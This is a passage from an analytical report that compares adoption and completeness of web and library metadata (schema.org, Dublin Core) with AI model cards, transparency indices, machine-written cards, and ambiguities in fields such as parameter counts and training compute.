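The added 1 prevents a division by zero when no site used the term before. The Product class, for example, appeared on 56,537 sites in 2013 and 89,683 in 2014, so its use grew by a factor of 1.59. The number of schema.org sites grew by a factor of 1.83. Dividing 1.59 by 1.83 gives 0.87, so more sites used Product, but they made up a smaller share of all schema.org sites. The researchers counted a new term as successfully adopted at 1.05 or above, and a retired term as successfully abandoned at 0.95 or below.

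Many of the terms that schema.org added in the first period did not appear in any of the crawls, including 113 of the 233 new classes and 109 of the 389 new properties. Some of the unused classes were medical ones, such as Nerve and Vein, which schema.org had imported with a large existing vocabulary. Others described actions and were used mainly in emails, which a web crawl doesn't reach. The figure of 113 therefore somewhat overstates how many classes failed, but a long schema doesn't guarantee detailed records.

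The terms that passed the test differed widely in how many sites used them. WebSite went from 2 sites in 2013 to 1,648 in 2014, while Airline went from none to 5. The seven classes that Google promoted with richer search results all scored below 0.95. This is some evidence against the view that richer results drove adoption, although all seven classes were already on more than a thousand sites in 2013 and kept gaining sites. Many of the new adopters may have been sites whose software marked up only the basic page structure.

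Of 32 replacements for superseded schema.org properties, only nine passed the test for adoption. One was blogPost, which replaced blogPosts and went from 5,445 sites to 33,946. For the other 23, usage of the old name usually fell without any clear move to the new one. By the researchers' measure, usage fell for 29 of the 32 superseded properties, but these falls don't necessarily show that publishers were dropping the old names. Product's usage also fell on that measure, in a year when the number of sites using it rose by more than half.

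Publishers also influenced the schema. It defines what each property may describe and what kinds of value it may take, but sites often ignored these limits. In 2012, for instance, 255 sites used "brand" to describe an organisation, which the schema did not yet allow. Meusel and colleagues tested whether the more common unofficial uses were more likely to become official later. They scored how well a use's frequency predicted this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

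| Change to the schema | Average score |
|---|---|
| New class | 0.51 |
| New property | 0.64 |
| Change in what a property may describe | 0.74 |
| Change in the values a property may take | 0.97 |

Existing use predicted changes to definitions fairly well but barely predicted new classes. The two highest scores are based on only six changes that the researchers could detect in advance. Schema.org also discussed proposals in public, so some sites may have been following those discussions. Either way, broader definitions are convenient for publishers but can cause problems for a consumer whose rule assumes the narrower one.

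Meusel and colleagues also report that sites came to describe things more uniformly. They measured variety with entropy, which is high when many different patterns of fields are about equally common. Their normalised entropy fell about 25-fold between 2012 and 2014. But the formula divides by the total number of patterns in the crawl, counting repeats, and the amount of data grew about 29-fold over the same period. This growth could account for the whole fall.

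The comparison between 2013 and 2014 is more useful because total data grew by only 6%, though individual classes may have grown faster. Among the most common classes, 37 became more uniform, including six of the seven that Google promoted, and 17 became less uniform. The researchers suggest that both Google's requirements and widely used site software encouraged uniformity. That is plausible, but their effects can't be separated using the crawl data.

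### What happened when Google stopped showing the results

If publishers add markup to get richer search results, the markup may disappear when those results do. Google has now withdrawn enough of these results to give some idea of whether this happens.

In August 2023, Google (2023) stopped regularly showing FAQ results, the expandable questions and answers that sites obtained with FAQPage markup, except for authoritative government and health sites. It also limited how-to results to desktop computers, then dropped them that September. FAQ results ended for all sites on 7 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

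Google withdrew other features in a similar way. In *Farewell, Sitelinks Search Box* (2024), it announced that in November it would remove the search box shown with some sites' results, because usage had dropped. In June 2025, Google (2025) listed seven more types for removal, including course information, vehicle listings and ClaimReview, a format for publishing fact-checks. It said these displays were not commonly used and no longer added significant value. Google kept one of the seven, Book Actions, because a search feature still used it, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features* reports.

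Most available evidence suggests that sites kept the markup. The Web Almanac found FAQPage on 0.2% of desktop pages in 2022 and 0.6% in 2024, and concluded that the 2023 withdrawal had limited impact. These two figures don't rule out a rise before August 2023 followed by a smaller fall. The evidence is clearer for SearchAction, the class behind the search box, which Meusel and colleagues found on 11 sites in 2014. In May 2026, 18 months after Google removed the box, it was on more than 10 million domains.

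The other withdrawn types also remain in use. In the same release, FAQPage was on 1 million to 10 million domains, HowTo on 100,000 to 1 million, and ClaimReview on 1,000 to 10,000. These ranges are so wide that FAQPage could have fallen from 9 million domains to 2 million without leaving its range, and no earlier release exists for comparison.

Publishers have little reason to remove old markup. Google told site owners that they could delete it but didn't need to, since unused markup causes no problems in search. A plugin that writes SearchAction will keep writing it until its developer changes the code. Some owners may also hope that another service that reads the markup will reward them. PPC Land quotes Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, who saw advice "spreading like wildfire" that FAQ markup was critical for appearing in AI-generated answers.

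The withdrawals also weaken error checking. When Google retires a type, it removes that type from its public testing tool and from Search Console, where site owners see reports about their markup. An owner whose markup for that type breaks then gets no warning from Google and loses no search display. Adoption can therefore remain high after the main incentive to keep the markup accurate has gone. Neither the Web Almanac's percentages nor Google's domain counts show whether accuracy has fallen.

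### Doctorow's seven reasons in hindsight

Schema.org was most successful at overcoming site owners' laziness. Software filled in fields that owners would have skipped, and the chance of a better search listing gave other owners a reason to fill them in themselves.

Some carelessness remained in schema.org markup. Selvam and Kejriwal counted about 14,500 misspellings of schema.org's web address, against 836 million correct uses. One would expect such a low error rate when software generates the markup or people copy it from examples. The values were less reliable. The researchers found product codes entered as product names, and language labels that did not match the language of the text.

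Doctorow also thought that rivals would never agree on a neutral schema. Schema.org avoided this problem because a few companies controlled the search results. They made most of the early decisions in private, and publishers had a strong reason to accept them. The project later made its decisions in public forums. Schema.org also allowed more than one way of describing things. For example, librarians and online shops both need to distinguish a product from its versions, and schema.org let them do so differently.

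Schema.org did not stop site owners from lying in their markup, and search engines have had to police spam themselves. It may also have strengthened the influence of metrics, since site owners had the most reason to add whatever markup Google would display. Neither problem stopped adoption, because a search engine can tolerate a fair amount of bad data.

The remaining objection, that people don't know themselves, barely applied to schema.org, because its most common fields cover things that a site owner knows, such as a name, an address or a publication date. AI records have fields that are much harder to fill in, because a developer may not know all of a model's weaknesses, or how it will behave in a setting that nobody has tested. Even an honest developer may be no more reliable on those fields than Nielsen's families were.

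### Who rewards AI records

For AI models, Hugging Face comes closest to the role that search engines played for schema.org. Its search filters give developers who want downloads a reason to fill in the language and licence. Training frameworks that load data through Croissant records give dataset publishers a similar incentive. Search gives them a weaker one. Search Engine Roundtable reports that, according to Google, only its separate Dataset Search uses schema.org's dataset markup, on which Croissant builds, and its main search engine does not.

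These incentives favour the fields that help people find and load things. No consumer of comparable reach seems to reward developers for describing a model's limitations accurately. Leaderboards reward high test scores, whether or not the scores are a fair measure. Large buyers could refuse models with incomplete records, and governments can require disclosure by law. A single company's release gate is unlikely to change what developers publish unless many others adopt the same rule.

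Schema.org's division of labour may also be wrong for AI disclosure. Guha and colleagues advise putting the complexity on whichever side has fewer members, which on the web meant a handful of search engines rather than millions of site owners. A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and a great many business customers use them. By the same reasoning, the developers should take on most of the complexity by stating units, test conditions and exact versions, so that each customer doesn't have to reconstruct them. The new formats mostly don't ask for this.

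## Completeness of library and AI model records

A developer can adopt a disclosure format and leave most of it blank, and a record with no blanks may still be false. The Larkspur-2 record would be just as complete if its developer had made up the safety score. A developer that ran no safety test and honestly left the score blank would have a less complete record.

How complete a record is depends on which fields someone expects it to have. Shreeves, Knutson and colleagues (2005), in *Is ‘quality’ metadata ‘shareable’ metadata?*, define completeness as how closely a record matches the ideal one for a given activity, so a record can be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. Some museums in their study often left the title field empty and put the information in the description, since an object such as a rock has no obvious title.

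The result also depends on whether one counts fields or whole records. If publishers fill each of eight expected fields 90% of the time and the gaps fall at random, only 43% of records have all eight (0.9 to the power of eight). A rule that compares several fields needs all of them in the same record, so the average completeness of fields overstates how often the rule can be applied.

Shreeves and colleagues checked samples of the Dublin Core records that four US digital collections had shared. They used a published guideline under which a record should include eight of the fifteen Dublin Core elements: title, creator, subject, description, date, format, identifier and rights.

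| Collection | Records | Incomplete | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, artefacts and texts from many institutions | 27,444 | 69% | creator and format, each absent from about 41% of records |
| Photographs at a large academic library | 14,425 | 71% | description, absent from 74% |
| Legal documents, letters and maps from two small partners | 1,599 | 43% | records with only a title and identifier |
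| Texts at a small academic library | 35 | 100% | five of the eight elements, absent from every record |

Most of the large academic library's records were incomplete, but nearly all of those lacked only a description. The library filled each of the other seven elements in at least 99% of its records, so about 91% of the expected fields held a value.

The third collection missed the guideline only because its software exported a nearly empty placeholder for each part of a multi-page document. Staff had no way to exclude these placeholders.

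The 35 texts worked well on the library's own website, where search also used the full text and richer fields. In the shared catalogue, users were unlikely to find them. An AI model with a detailed card but a sparse header has a similar problem when a release gate reads only the header.

### Harvested library records, 2001 to 2006

Ward (2004), in *Unqualified Dublin Core usage in OAI‐PMH data providers*, counted how 100 institutions that shared records through OAI-PMH used the fifteen Dublin Core elements, though only 82 had records to analyse. Most of the schema saw little use. Five elements (creator, identifier, title, date and type) made up 71% of all use, compared with the 33% expected if all fifteen were used equally. At 54% of the 82 institutions, creator and identifier alone made up about half. These figures can't be used to work out how many records lacked a date or a rights statement,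 because an element can appear several times in one record, as creator does when an article has six authors.

Over the next few years library organisations published a lot of advice on writing records for others to use. Jackson, Han and colleagues (2008), in *Dublin Core Metadata Harvested Through OAI-PMH*, hoped to find that records had improved as a result. They checked 300,000 records from 35 repositories, dated from 2001 to 2006, for the same eight elements Shreeves and colleagues had used. The share of records with all eight fell significantly. The description and format elements declined most after 2003. Overall, 96% of records had a title, an identifier and a subject, but only 52% had a rights statement and 39% a creator.

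Counting repositories instead of records would have hidden much of this missing information, because 32 of the 35 repositories used the creator element in at least one record. Some of the missing creators were probably unknown, since 85% of the records described images and nobody may know who took an old photograph.

Direct feedback doesn't seem to have helped either. Jackson and colleagues also looked at a second catalogue, with 630,441 records from 28 repositories. Its staff had advised each repository individually, but it showed the same decline.

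The overall fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual institutions got worse. The researchers followed six repositories over time and found that only one changed its practice, by starting to put creators' names in the right element. If repositories outside those six were equally steady, the fall could have come from newer contributors supplying thinner records. Jackson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that cataloguers became more selective about which elements suited their own users as their projects matured. This would make sense for each institution but would leave less to search in a shared catalogue.

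Software made a clearer difference. Every repository that used CONTENTdm, a ready-made system for digital collections, filled all eight elements in at least half of its records, compared with 44% of the other repositories. Jackson and colleagues think the reason may be CONTENTdm's default template, which shows the Dublin Core elements to the person entering data. Projects with fewer than ten staff, and institutions with no earlier digital projects, were also more likely to have full records.

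Many elements that would count as filled held the wrong information, often because institutions had converted their records from another format. One record had "New York : Aldon Music, Inc., 1951" as its publisher. If its date element was empty, a completeness count would mark the date as missing even though it was in the record. In another record, a single list of authors had been split at the commas into three creators called "Pica,", "l.," and "et al." Some repositories filled the format element with "web browser", which describes how to view an item rather than what it is.

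### The cost of a simple design

The US National Science Digital Library tried to run a catalogue of over a million records without cataloguers. *Metadata aggregation and "automated digital libraries"* (Lagoze, Krafft and colleagues, 2006) describes its first three years. The National Science Foundation provided about $4 million a year and expected most of it to be spent on development rather than daily operations. Outside collections were to write simple Dublin Core records, and a program would gather them through OAI-PMH. The team chose both standards because they had a reputation as "low-barrier".

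Contributors had to know the subject and how teachers would use the material, understand cataloguing conventions, and be able to run a server that followed the protocol. Very few collections had a person or team with all three kinds of expertise, and many had only one person, working part-time. In 2004 the foundation made sharing records a condition of its grants to these collections, which made some more willing to share but did not give them the skills. On average, the library exchanged 98 emails with a collection before its first successful harvest, and one collection took two years.

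The difficulties continued after a collection joined. Over two years the library made more than 2,600 attempts to harvest about 113 collections, and 64% succeeded. The monthly failure rate stayed between 25% and 50%. Staff made special efforts to reduce it in September 2004 and August 2005, which brought in a lot of new material but had no lasting effect on the rate. Only 23% of failures came from temporary faults such as a network outage. Most of the others came from errors in the data or the server, and harvesting generally could not resume until the contributor fixed them.

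A server could pass validation when a collection joined and fail months later, after someone upgraded its software or added a record with an invalid character. Contributors rarely rechecked their own servers, so although harvesting was automated, the library's staff had to find the faults and explain them. Email archives for eight representative contributors averaged about 170 messages a year each. Some were routine notices of success, but most concerned failures.

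Deletions were also hard to track. Fewer than half of the institutions using the protocol claimed to keep a permanent list of the records they had withdrawn, and some of those did not actually keep one. So the library often had to download a whole collection again to find out which records were gone. A registry that harvested AI records in the same way could keep listing a model after its developer had withdrawn it for safety reasons.

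Some contributors also entered filler such as "no abstract submitted", which the library's software removed. Other collections gave the address of their front page for a whole set of items instead of each item's own address. The software also removed duplicates and tidied language codes, but Lagoze and colleagues concluded that a sparse record "is still minimally descriptive even after multiple quality repairs".

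The library had taken its plan from WorldCat, a service that collects catalogue records from many libraries and redistributes them. Lagoze and colleagues believe WorldCat works because libraries share a professional culture, whereas the people running the science collections varied widely in commitment and skill. This is an informed opinion based on their attempt to copy WorldCat, as they didn't measure its records. Libraries also have a practical reason to care about the quality of WorldCat's records, because they can reuse them.

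AI developers are more like the science collections, since they range from large companies to hobbyists and few have training in documentation. Hugging Face hosts the model card beside the model, so developers don't have to run a server, but they still need to know what to write on the card.

### Hugging Face cards in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of what model cards contain. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched each card for keywords to check for particular sections.

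| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most cards had neither a section on how the model performed nor one on where it fails, though anyone deciding whether to trust the model would want to know both. A rule requiring both sections would have rejected at least 84% of the cards, along with all the models that had no card. A program could use even less of this information than these figures suggest, because the sections are prose.

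Training sections became more common over time, but evaluation and limitations sections became rarer. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the arrival of many new, less careful uploaders may explain much of the decline. A changing mix of repositories may have had a similar effect in the library data.

Environmental impact was the only neglected topic whose share rose, and software wrote most of the sections on it. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 used the exact wording of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. Only 97 of the 32,111 cards covered the topic in any other way.

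The journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), reports that 20% of the 100 most downloaded models and 10.2% of the top 500 had every section recommended by Hugging Face's guidelines. The list of recommended sections presumably left out environmental impact, because only 9% of the top 100 covered it. Including it would have cut the 20% figure to 9% or less without any change to the cards.

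A section can also be present without being very informative. Among the top 100 models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", and about half described a specific limitation. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but it gives a buyer little idea of when the model will fail.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload with those of 92 similar models that received no new card.

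In the first batch, with 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group. In the second, with 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. Because the larger batch showed no effect, the trial is weak evidence that a fuller card attracts users.

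Even a clear rise in downloads would have shown only that users like a full card. The employee who wrote the cards had not built most of these models and presumably relied on published information. An employee working this way can describe what a model is for and how to run it, but can't reveal a weakness known only to its developer.

### Cards in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the site had grown about 30-fold. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881 had no card. The share without one had fallen from 57% to 33% in three years.

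About 1.52 million models, roughly two-thirds of the total, had no task label, even though search filters use this field and the site tries to infer it. Many uploads are probably experiments that nobody wants strangers to find, so their owners have no reason to add a label.

The two most frequent words in the 1.6 million card files were "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's card template prints "More Information Needed" under each heading until the author replaces it. The template also includes "mixed precision", a training technique, as an example of what to enter. This could also explain the frequency of that phrase, which Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest may reflect developers' taste for specific details. A keyword search like the one Liang and colleagues used could find a limitations heading and count the section as filled even if it contains only the placeholder.

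Bajcsy and Keyrouz also compared cards with the September 2025 outline of NIST's documentation template. Among 39 of the most popular models, 54% of the cards had at least one heading that loosely matched the model template. Among 92 more typical models, only 35% of the cards met this very lenient test.

They then ranked models by downloads and, separately, by how many words each card shared with NIST's outline. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.33 for the 92 typical models, 0.31 for a sample of 16 drawn from the whole site, and about zero for the most downloaded models. The result for 16 models could easily be chance. The result for 92 is less likely to be, but it may reflect card length, since longer cards share more words with almost any document and developers may write more once a model becomes popular.

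The study's word matching also seems to have a fault. The study lists 28 words from NIST's outline that never appear in any Hugging Face card, including "which", "number" and "available", but it is hard to believe that 1.6 million files contain none of these. The fault probably matters less for the most frequent words, but it is a reason not to rely on the correlations. The correlations and the 2022 trial together provide at most weak evidence that the market rewards complete cards.

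Even the model cards that researchers praise have large gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checks ten cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. As a group, the praised cards covered 13 of the requirements, and the trending cards covered 11. All ten included some information on the quality of the training or evaluation. None explained how the model reaches its outputs or how users keep control over decisions, and the cards contained almost nothing on fairness.

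Developers aren't responsible for all of these gaps. The original 2019 proposal for model cards includes only 20 of the 43 items, so a developer could follow it and still miss more than half. Some items depend on whoever puts the model into a product. For example, a developer who releases a model for download can't explain how every future product will tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Leaving this out would make the card incomplete by the list of 43, but the developer wouldn't be hiding anything.

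Puhlfürß and colleagues think developers may treat model cards as marketing, which would explain why capabilities get so much more space than risks. A simpler explanation is that developers write down what they already have. Anyone who trains a model has a list of its settings, but bias tests and risk assessments take extra work that many developers may never have done.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

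Large AI companies have staff who could fill in any of these fields. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores such companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers themselves gathered public information on ten companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 14 companies submitted their own reports for the second edition in May 2024, and that these contained some information the companies had not published before.

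The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several of them stricter by requiring disclosures to provide useful information. The group of companies also changed. The 2025 edition covers 13, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney are among those scored for the first time.

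Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The new companies can't explain that drop, though the stricter indicators may explain part of it. The two averages don't measure how much less companies disclosed in 2025. They are better evidence of how much a score can depend on whether the checker accepts any answer or requires a useful one.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition avoid this problem because every company faced the same indicators. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. This spread suggests that most companies could disclose far more than they do. Stanford HAI similarly concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. A buyer comparing all 13 companies by a fixed rule would have to use the few topics that even the lowest scorers cover.

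Companies that release their models openly also leave gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Users can download these models and inspect their parameters, but they can't find out exactly what data the models were trained on.

### Cards written by software

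Writing cards for the 753,881 models without one would take about 500,000 hours at 40 minutes each, or a year of full-time work for 250 people. Software could do it much faster. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system called CardGen as evidence that automatic writing can make documentation more complete, and introduces a larger test of how well language models write it.

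One study used 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code page and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. A group of language models wrote a reference card from all three documents, and people checked samples. Ten language models then wrote the card from the paper alone. Completeness was measured as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the tested model also filled. A panel of other language models rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

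| Model tested | Completeness of model cards | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 4.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 3.94 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 22% | 4.28 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18% | 4.00 |

Completeness was a poor guide to quality in these results. Gemini-2.5-Flash filled a quarter as many of the expected fields as Gemma-3-27B but scored slightly higher for quality. Newer models would probably fill more fields.

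The completeness measure also does not penalize text in fields that are blank on the reference card, so a program that wrote something in every field would score 100%. A registry that ranked cards by the number of filled fields would have the same weakness, which software can easily exploit.

Software tends to produce text even when it has no relevant information. Zhang and colleagues compared drafts from the three models that helped to write the reference cards. The drafts were most alike on topics such as ethical considerations, mostly because the source documents contained little about them and the models produced similar placeholder text. Agreement between the models was therefore often a sign of missing information, though a buyer could reasonably take it as a sign of reliability.

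Even the most complete model missed 21% of the fields. Also giving it the code page and the Hugging Face page made almost no difference, and the ratings from two human judges changed by about 0.02 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble finding details scattered through long documents. Better models may overcome that, but no model can extract the result of a test nobody ran or the name of a data source the developer never published.

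Whether a filled field adds evidence therefore depends on how the software obtained the value. AutoTrain trains the model itself, so it can estimate emissions from the training run. A language model working from a paper can only restate what the developer has already published. This helps programs that need named fields, but it adds no evidence and may introduce mistakes. The developer may never have read the result or agreed to vouch for it.

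When software fills in a blank field, it can also hide that the developer provided nothing. A buyer who sees a blank limitations field can ask the developer about it, but has no reason to ask if the field contains a plausible paragraph about possible bias in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review. The system that wrote their reference cards also attached a supporting quotation, a source and a confidence rating to each field. These could let a consumer separate facts the developer published from the software's guesses. In a Hugging Face card header, as in the Yi-34B record, a generated value looks the same as one the developer typed.

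## Semantic drift in shared fields

A program can misread even a complete record if the publisher and the consumer understand its fields differently. One cause is semantic drift, in which a field keeps its name while its meaning changes. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015) describes two kinds. A concept's features may change gradually as its subject develops, or different groups of users may reinterpret it in a new context.

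Drift is easy to confuse with other problems. If a schema never says whether its "test date" field means the day the test started or the day it ended, the field is ambiguous, and publishers never shared a meaning that could drift. If everyone agrees that it means the day the test ended and a developer types the wrong year, that is an error. If the schema's owners announce that version 2 will use the start date, the meaning changes, but a program can still interpret any record that states its version.

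The meaning of a shared field can change without any announcement. "Test date" may have been clear when a test took an afternoon, but once developers test continuously, some may enter the first day of testing and others the most recent. Checking individual values won't fix this, because each developer entered the date they intended.

### Label, definition and instances

*Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) divides a concept's meaning into its label, its intension (the properties that define it) and its extension (the things it applies to). The paper's main example is the European Union. Its label changed from European Community to European Union. Its intension changed as a union based on economic treaties took on political, military and social roles. Its extension grew from 25 countries to 27 between 2006 and 2007. A program that only matches names would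 detect the change in label but miss the other two.

Changes in a label's extension, the set of things it refers to, are often harmless. "Government of the Netherlands" referred to different people in 1999 and 2009, as anyone would expect. Drift in a shared field is more serious when the label stays the same but its intension, or definition, changes, because a rule written for the old definition keeps running.

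Wang and colleagues allow for two views of how a concept changes over time. Either it remains the same concept while its meaning changes, or each moment has its own concept, which turns into a very similar one at the next moment. On the second view a concept can split, for example when its label passes to one successor and its definition to another. They tried their methods in four case studies, which they don't present as a formal evaluation. In three of the studies, experts confirmed that some of the results were useful.

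A term can also become less informative just because more people use it. Pareti, Klein and Barker (2016), in *A Linked Data Scalability Challenge*, measured how much a program can infer about something from knowing only that it is, say, a person. For each fact that holds for more than half of the people in a dataset, they subtracted the share of people it doesn't hold for from the share it does, then added up the results. If everyone in a company's directory has an office number, that fact adds 1 to the total. If the company merges its directory with an equally large one in which nobody has an office number, the share falls to one half and the fact adds nothing.

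The researchers sampled 1,000 people from each of ten datasets that used the same term for a person. The datasets scored 9.6 on average, but the merged set scored 1.3. Some fall was likely, since the researchers also prove that merging separate datasets can never raise the score above their average. Because the measure counts shared facts, a low score doesn't prove that the datasets disagree about what a person is, but it shows the risk of writing a rule from one publisher's records and applying it to everyone's.

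### Dublin Core's overlapping elements

Dublin Core's definitions are short, and several of them overlap. The source element is for something the present item derives from, but that could also go in the relation element. The definitions of type and format both refer to an item's physical or digital form, so a cataloguer could reasonably enter "photograph" in either. Each institution tends to settle such questions by local habit, which works well within its own catalogue but can make its records inconsistent with those of other institutions when they are shared.

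In *An Assessment of Metadata Quality*, Bui and Park report how often three collections of digital images used each metadata element. An element can appear more than once in a record.

| Element | Collection A (203 records) | Collection B (215 records) | Collection C (241 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 0 | 150 | 235 |
| Format | 384 | 139 | 417 |
| Source | 362 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation | 121 | 98 | 4 |

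Park's analysis of the same 659 records found that cataloguers used type and format interchangeably, and source and relation inconsistently. The counts alone don't establish this, since they could reflect differences between the images. Bui and Park also cite a study of 400 other records in which the language element sometimes gave the language of the item and sometimes the language of the record.

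In their own data, just over a million records from the US National Science Digital Library, a collection usually filled in a given element in nearly all of its records or in almost none. This suggests that these habits are more institutional than individual.

Weagley, Gelches and Park (2010), in *Interoperability and Metadata Quality in Digital Video Repositories*, checked 150 records, 25 from each of six video collections. All 150 had a title, 149 a description and 144 a date. Only 82 had a creator, and the purpose of this element varied among the collections that used it.

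| Collection | Records with a creator | How the collection used the element |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Centre for the Moving Image | 25 | named itself, even for videos by individual artists |
| Ball State University | 14 | often named an organisation, and left student films without a creator |
| Folkstreams | 0 | left it empty |
| NJVid | 0 | listed creators as contributors instead |
| Shannon County Film | 25 | named the film-maker |
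| Windows on Maine | 18 | included contributors as well as creators |

A search for a film-maker's name in the creator element would therefore miss much of what the six collections hold. Weagley and colleagues found that records were generally consistent within a collection and that problems arose when collections were combined, so most of these entries aren't careless.

Date and coverage can overlap in a similar way. Coverage is for the place or period an item is about, so a film made in 1978 about the 1930s should have 1978 as its date and the 1930s as its coverage. Ball State's local scheme maps its "decade" field to coverage, which is correct only if the field gives the decade a film is about rather than the decade it was made.

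The study is small and covers a single period, so it is evidence of differences between communities but not of change over time. Weagley and colleagues still considered Dublin Core adequate for broad searches, which can tolerate more error than a release gate can.

### One record for one thing

Some of this confusion comes from breaking Dublin Core's one-to-one principle, under which each record should describe only one thing. If a library scans a photograph, for example, the paper print and the image file need separate records because they have different correct values for the same elements.

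| Element | Paper print | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the photographer | the library's technician |
| Date | 1932 | 2005 |
| Format | paper print | JPEG file |
| Identifier | shelf number | web address |

Under the rule, the library should write two linked records. Many libraries would rather write one, since it takes less work and users want to search for the 1932 photograph and then click on the image. But a record that combines the photographer and date from the first column with the format from the second describes a JPEG file made in 1932. Each value is true of either the photograph or the file, so checking the values one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

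Separate fields can help keep meanings distinct. Shannon County Film, for example, had one date field for when the film was shot, such as 26 November 1978, and another for publication, such as 2007. Simple Dublin Core has only one date element, so sharing the collection's records in that form puts both dates under the same name.

Folkstreams, an archive of documentary films, gave "text" as the type and "text/html" as the format in all 25 records that Weagley and colleagues checked. They count both values as errors, and for a film both are wrong. But both would be correct for the film's web page, so the software may have been describing the page.

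AI records can mix up facts about different things in the same way. A licence and a fingerprint belong to a model's files, whereas a test score belongs to those files together with the software and settings used to run them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for test results that records how the tester accessed the model, because the same files can give different results when different providers run them. If Larkspur-2's developer tested its own online service with a filter for harmful requests, the 0.93 in the record would be accurate for that service. A company that downloaded the files would get the Apache-2.0 licence, but the model might be less safe without the filter.

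### Total and active parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them to process every token (a word or piece of a word), so a "parameters" field has only one sensible meaning. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the number of parameters active for any one token is much smaller than the total. A developer could enter either number in the field.

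The choice matters for rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the 6 represents roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 20 trillion tokens.

| Parameters used | Estimated operations | Result under a limit of 10²⁵ |
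|---|---|---|
| 50 billion (active) | 6 × 10²⁴ | below |
| 1 trillion (total) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | above |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, and only one is above the legal limit. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that threshold as in force.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give a general rule for estimating compute, which is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Inactive parameters perform almost no operations, so this rule suggests counting only active parameters. The guidelines also give a shorter formula that uses the total number of parameters, P, but only for "some dense" large language models. Someone who copied the formula without that condition could overestimate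 a mixture-of-experts model's compute many times over.

Developers and researchers seem to have correctly concluded that the formula should use active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, applies it this way to one such model. So does *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions and adds a correction for the work of routing tokens. But a program reading a field labeled only "parameters" still can't determine whether the value is the total or the active count.

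This is drift in the strict sense, and close to what Wang and colleagues call a split. A new design separated two quantities that had been equal, so "parameters" could refer to either without anyone having redefined it.

Parameter count has also become a poor guide to scale. One of the European Commission's criteria for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10²³ operations to train. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took about 7.5 × 10²² operations, and one with only 600 million that took about 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used far more text. Only the smaller model meets the criterion.

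Replacing "parameters" with a field for training compute would help, but "training compute" also has two meanings in the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it means cumulative compute, which also includes generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer later discards some of that data. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to update parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private data, only the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the data were public, the developer wouldn't need to count the compute used to generate it.

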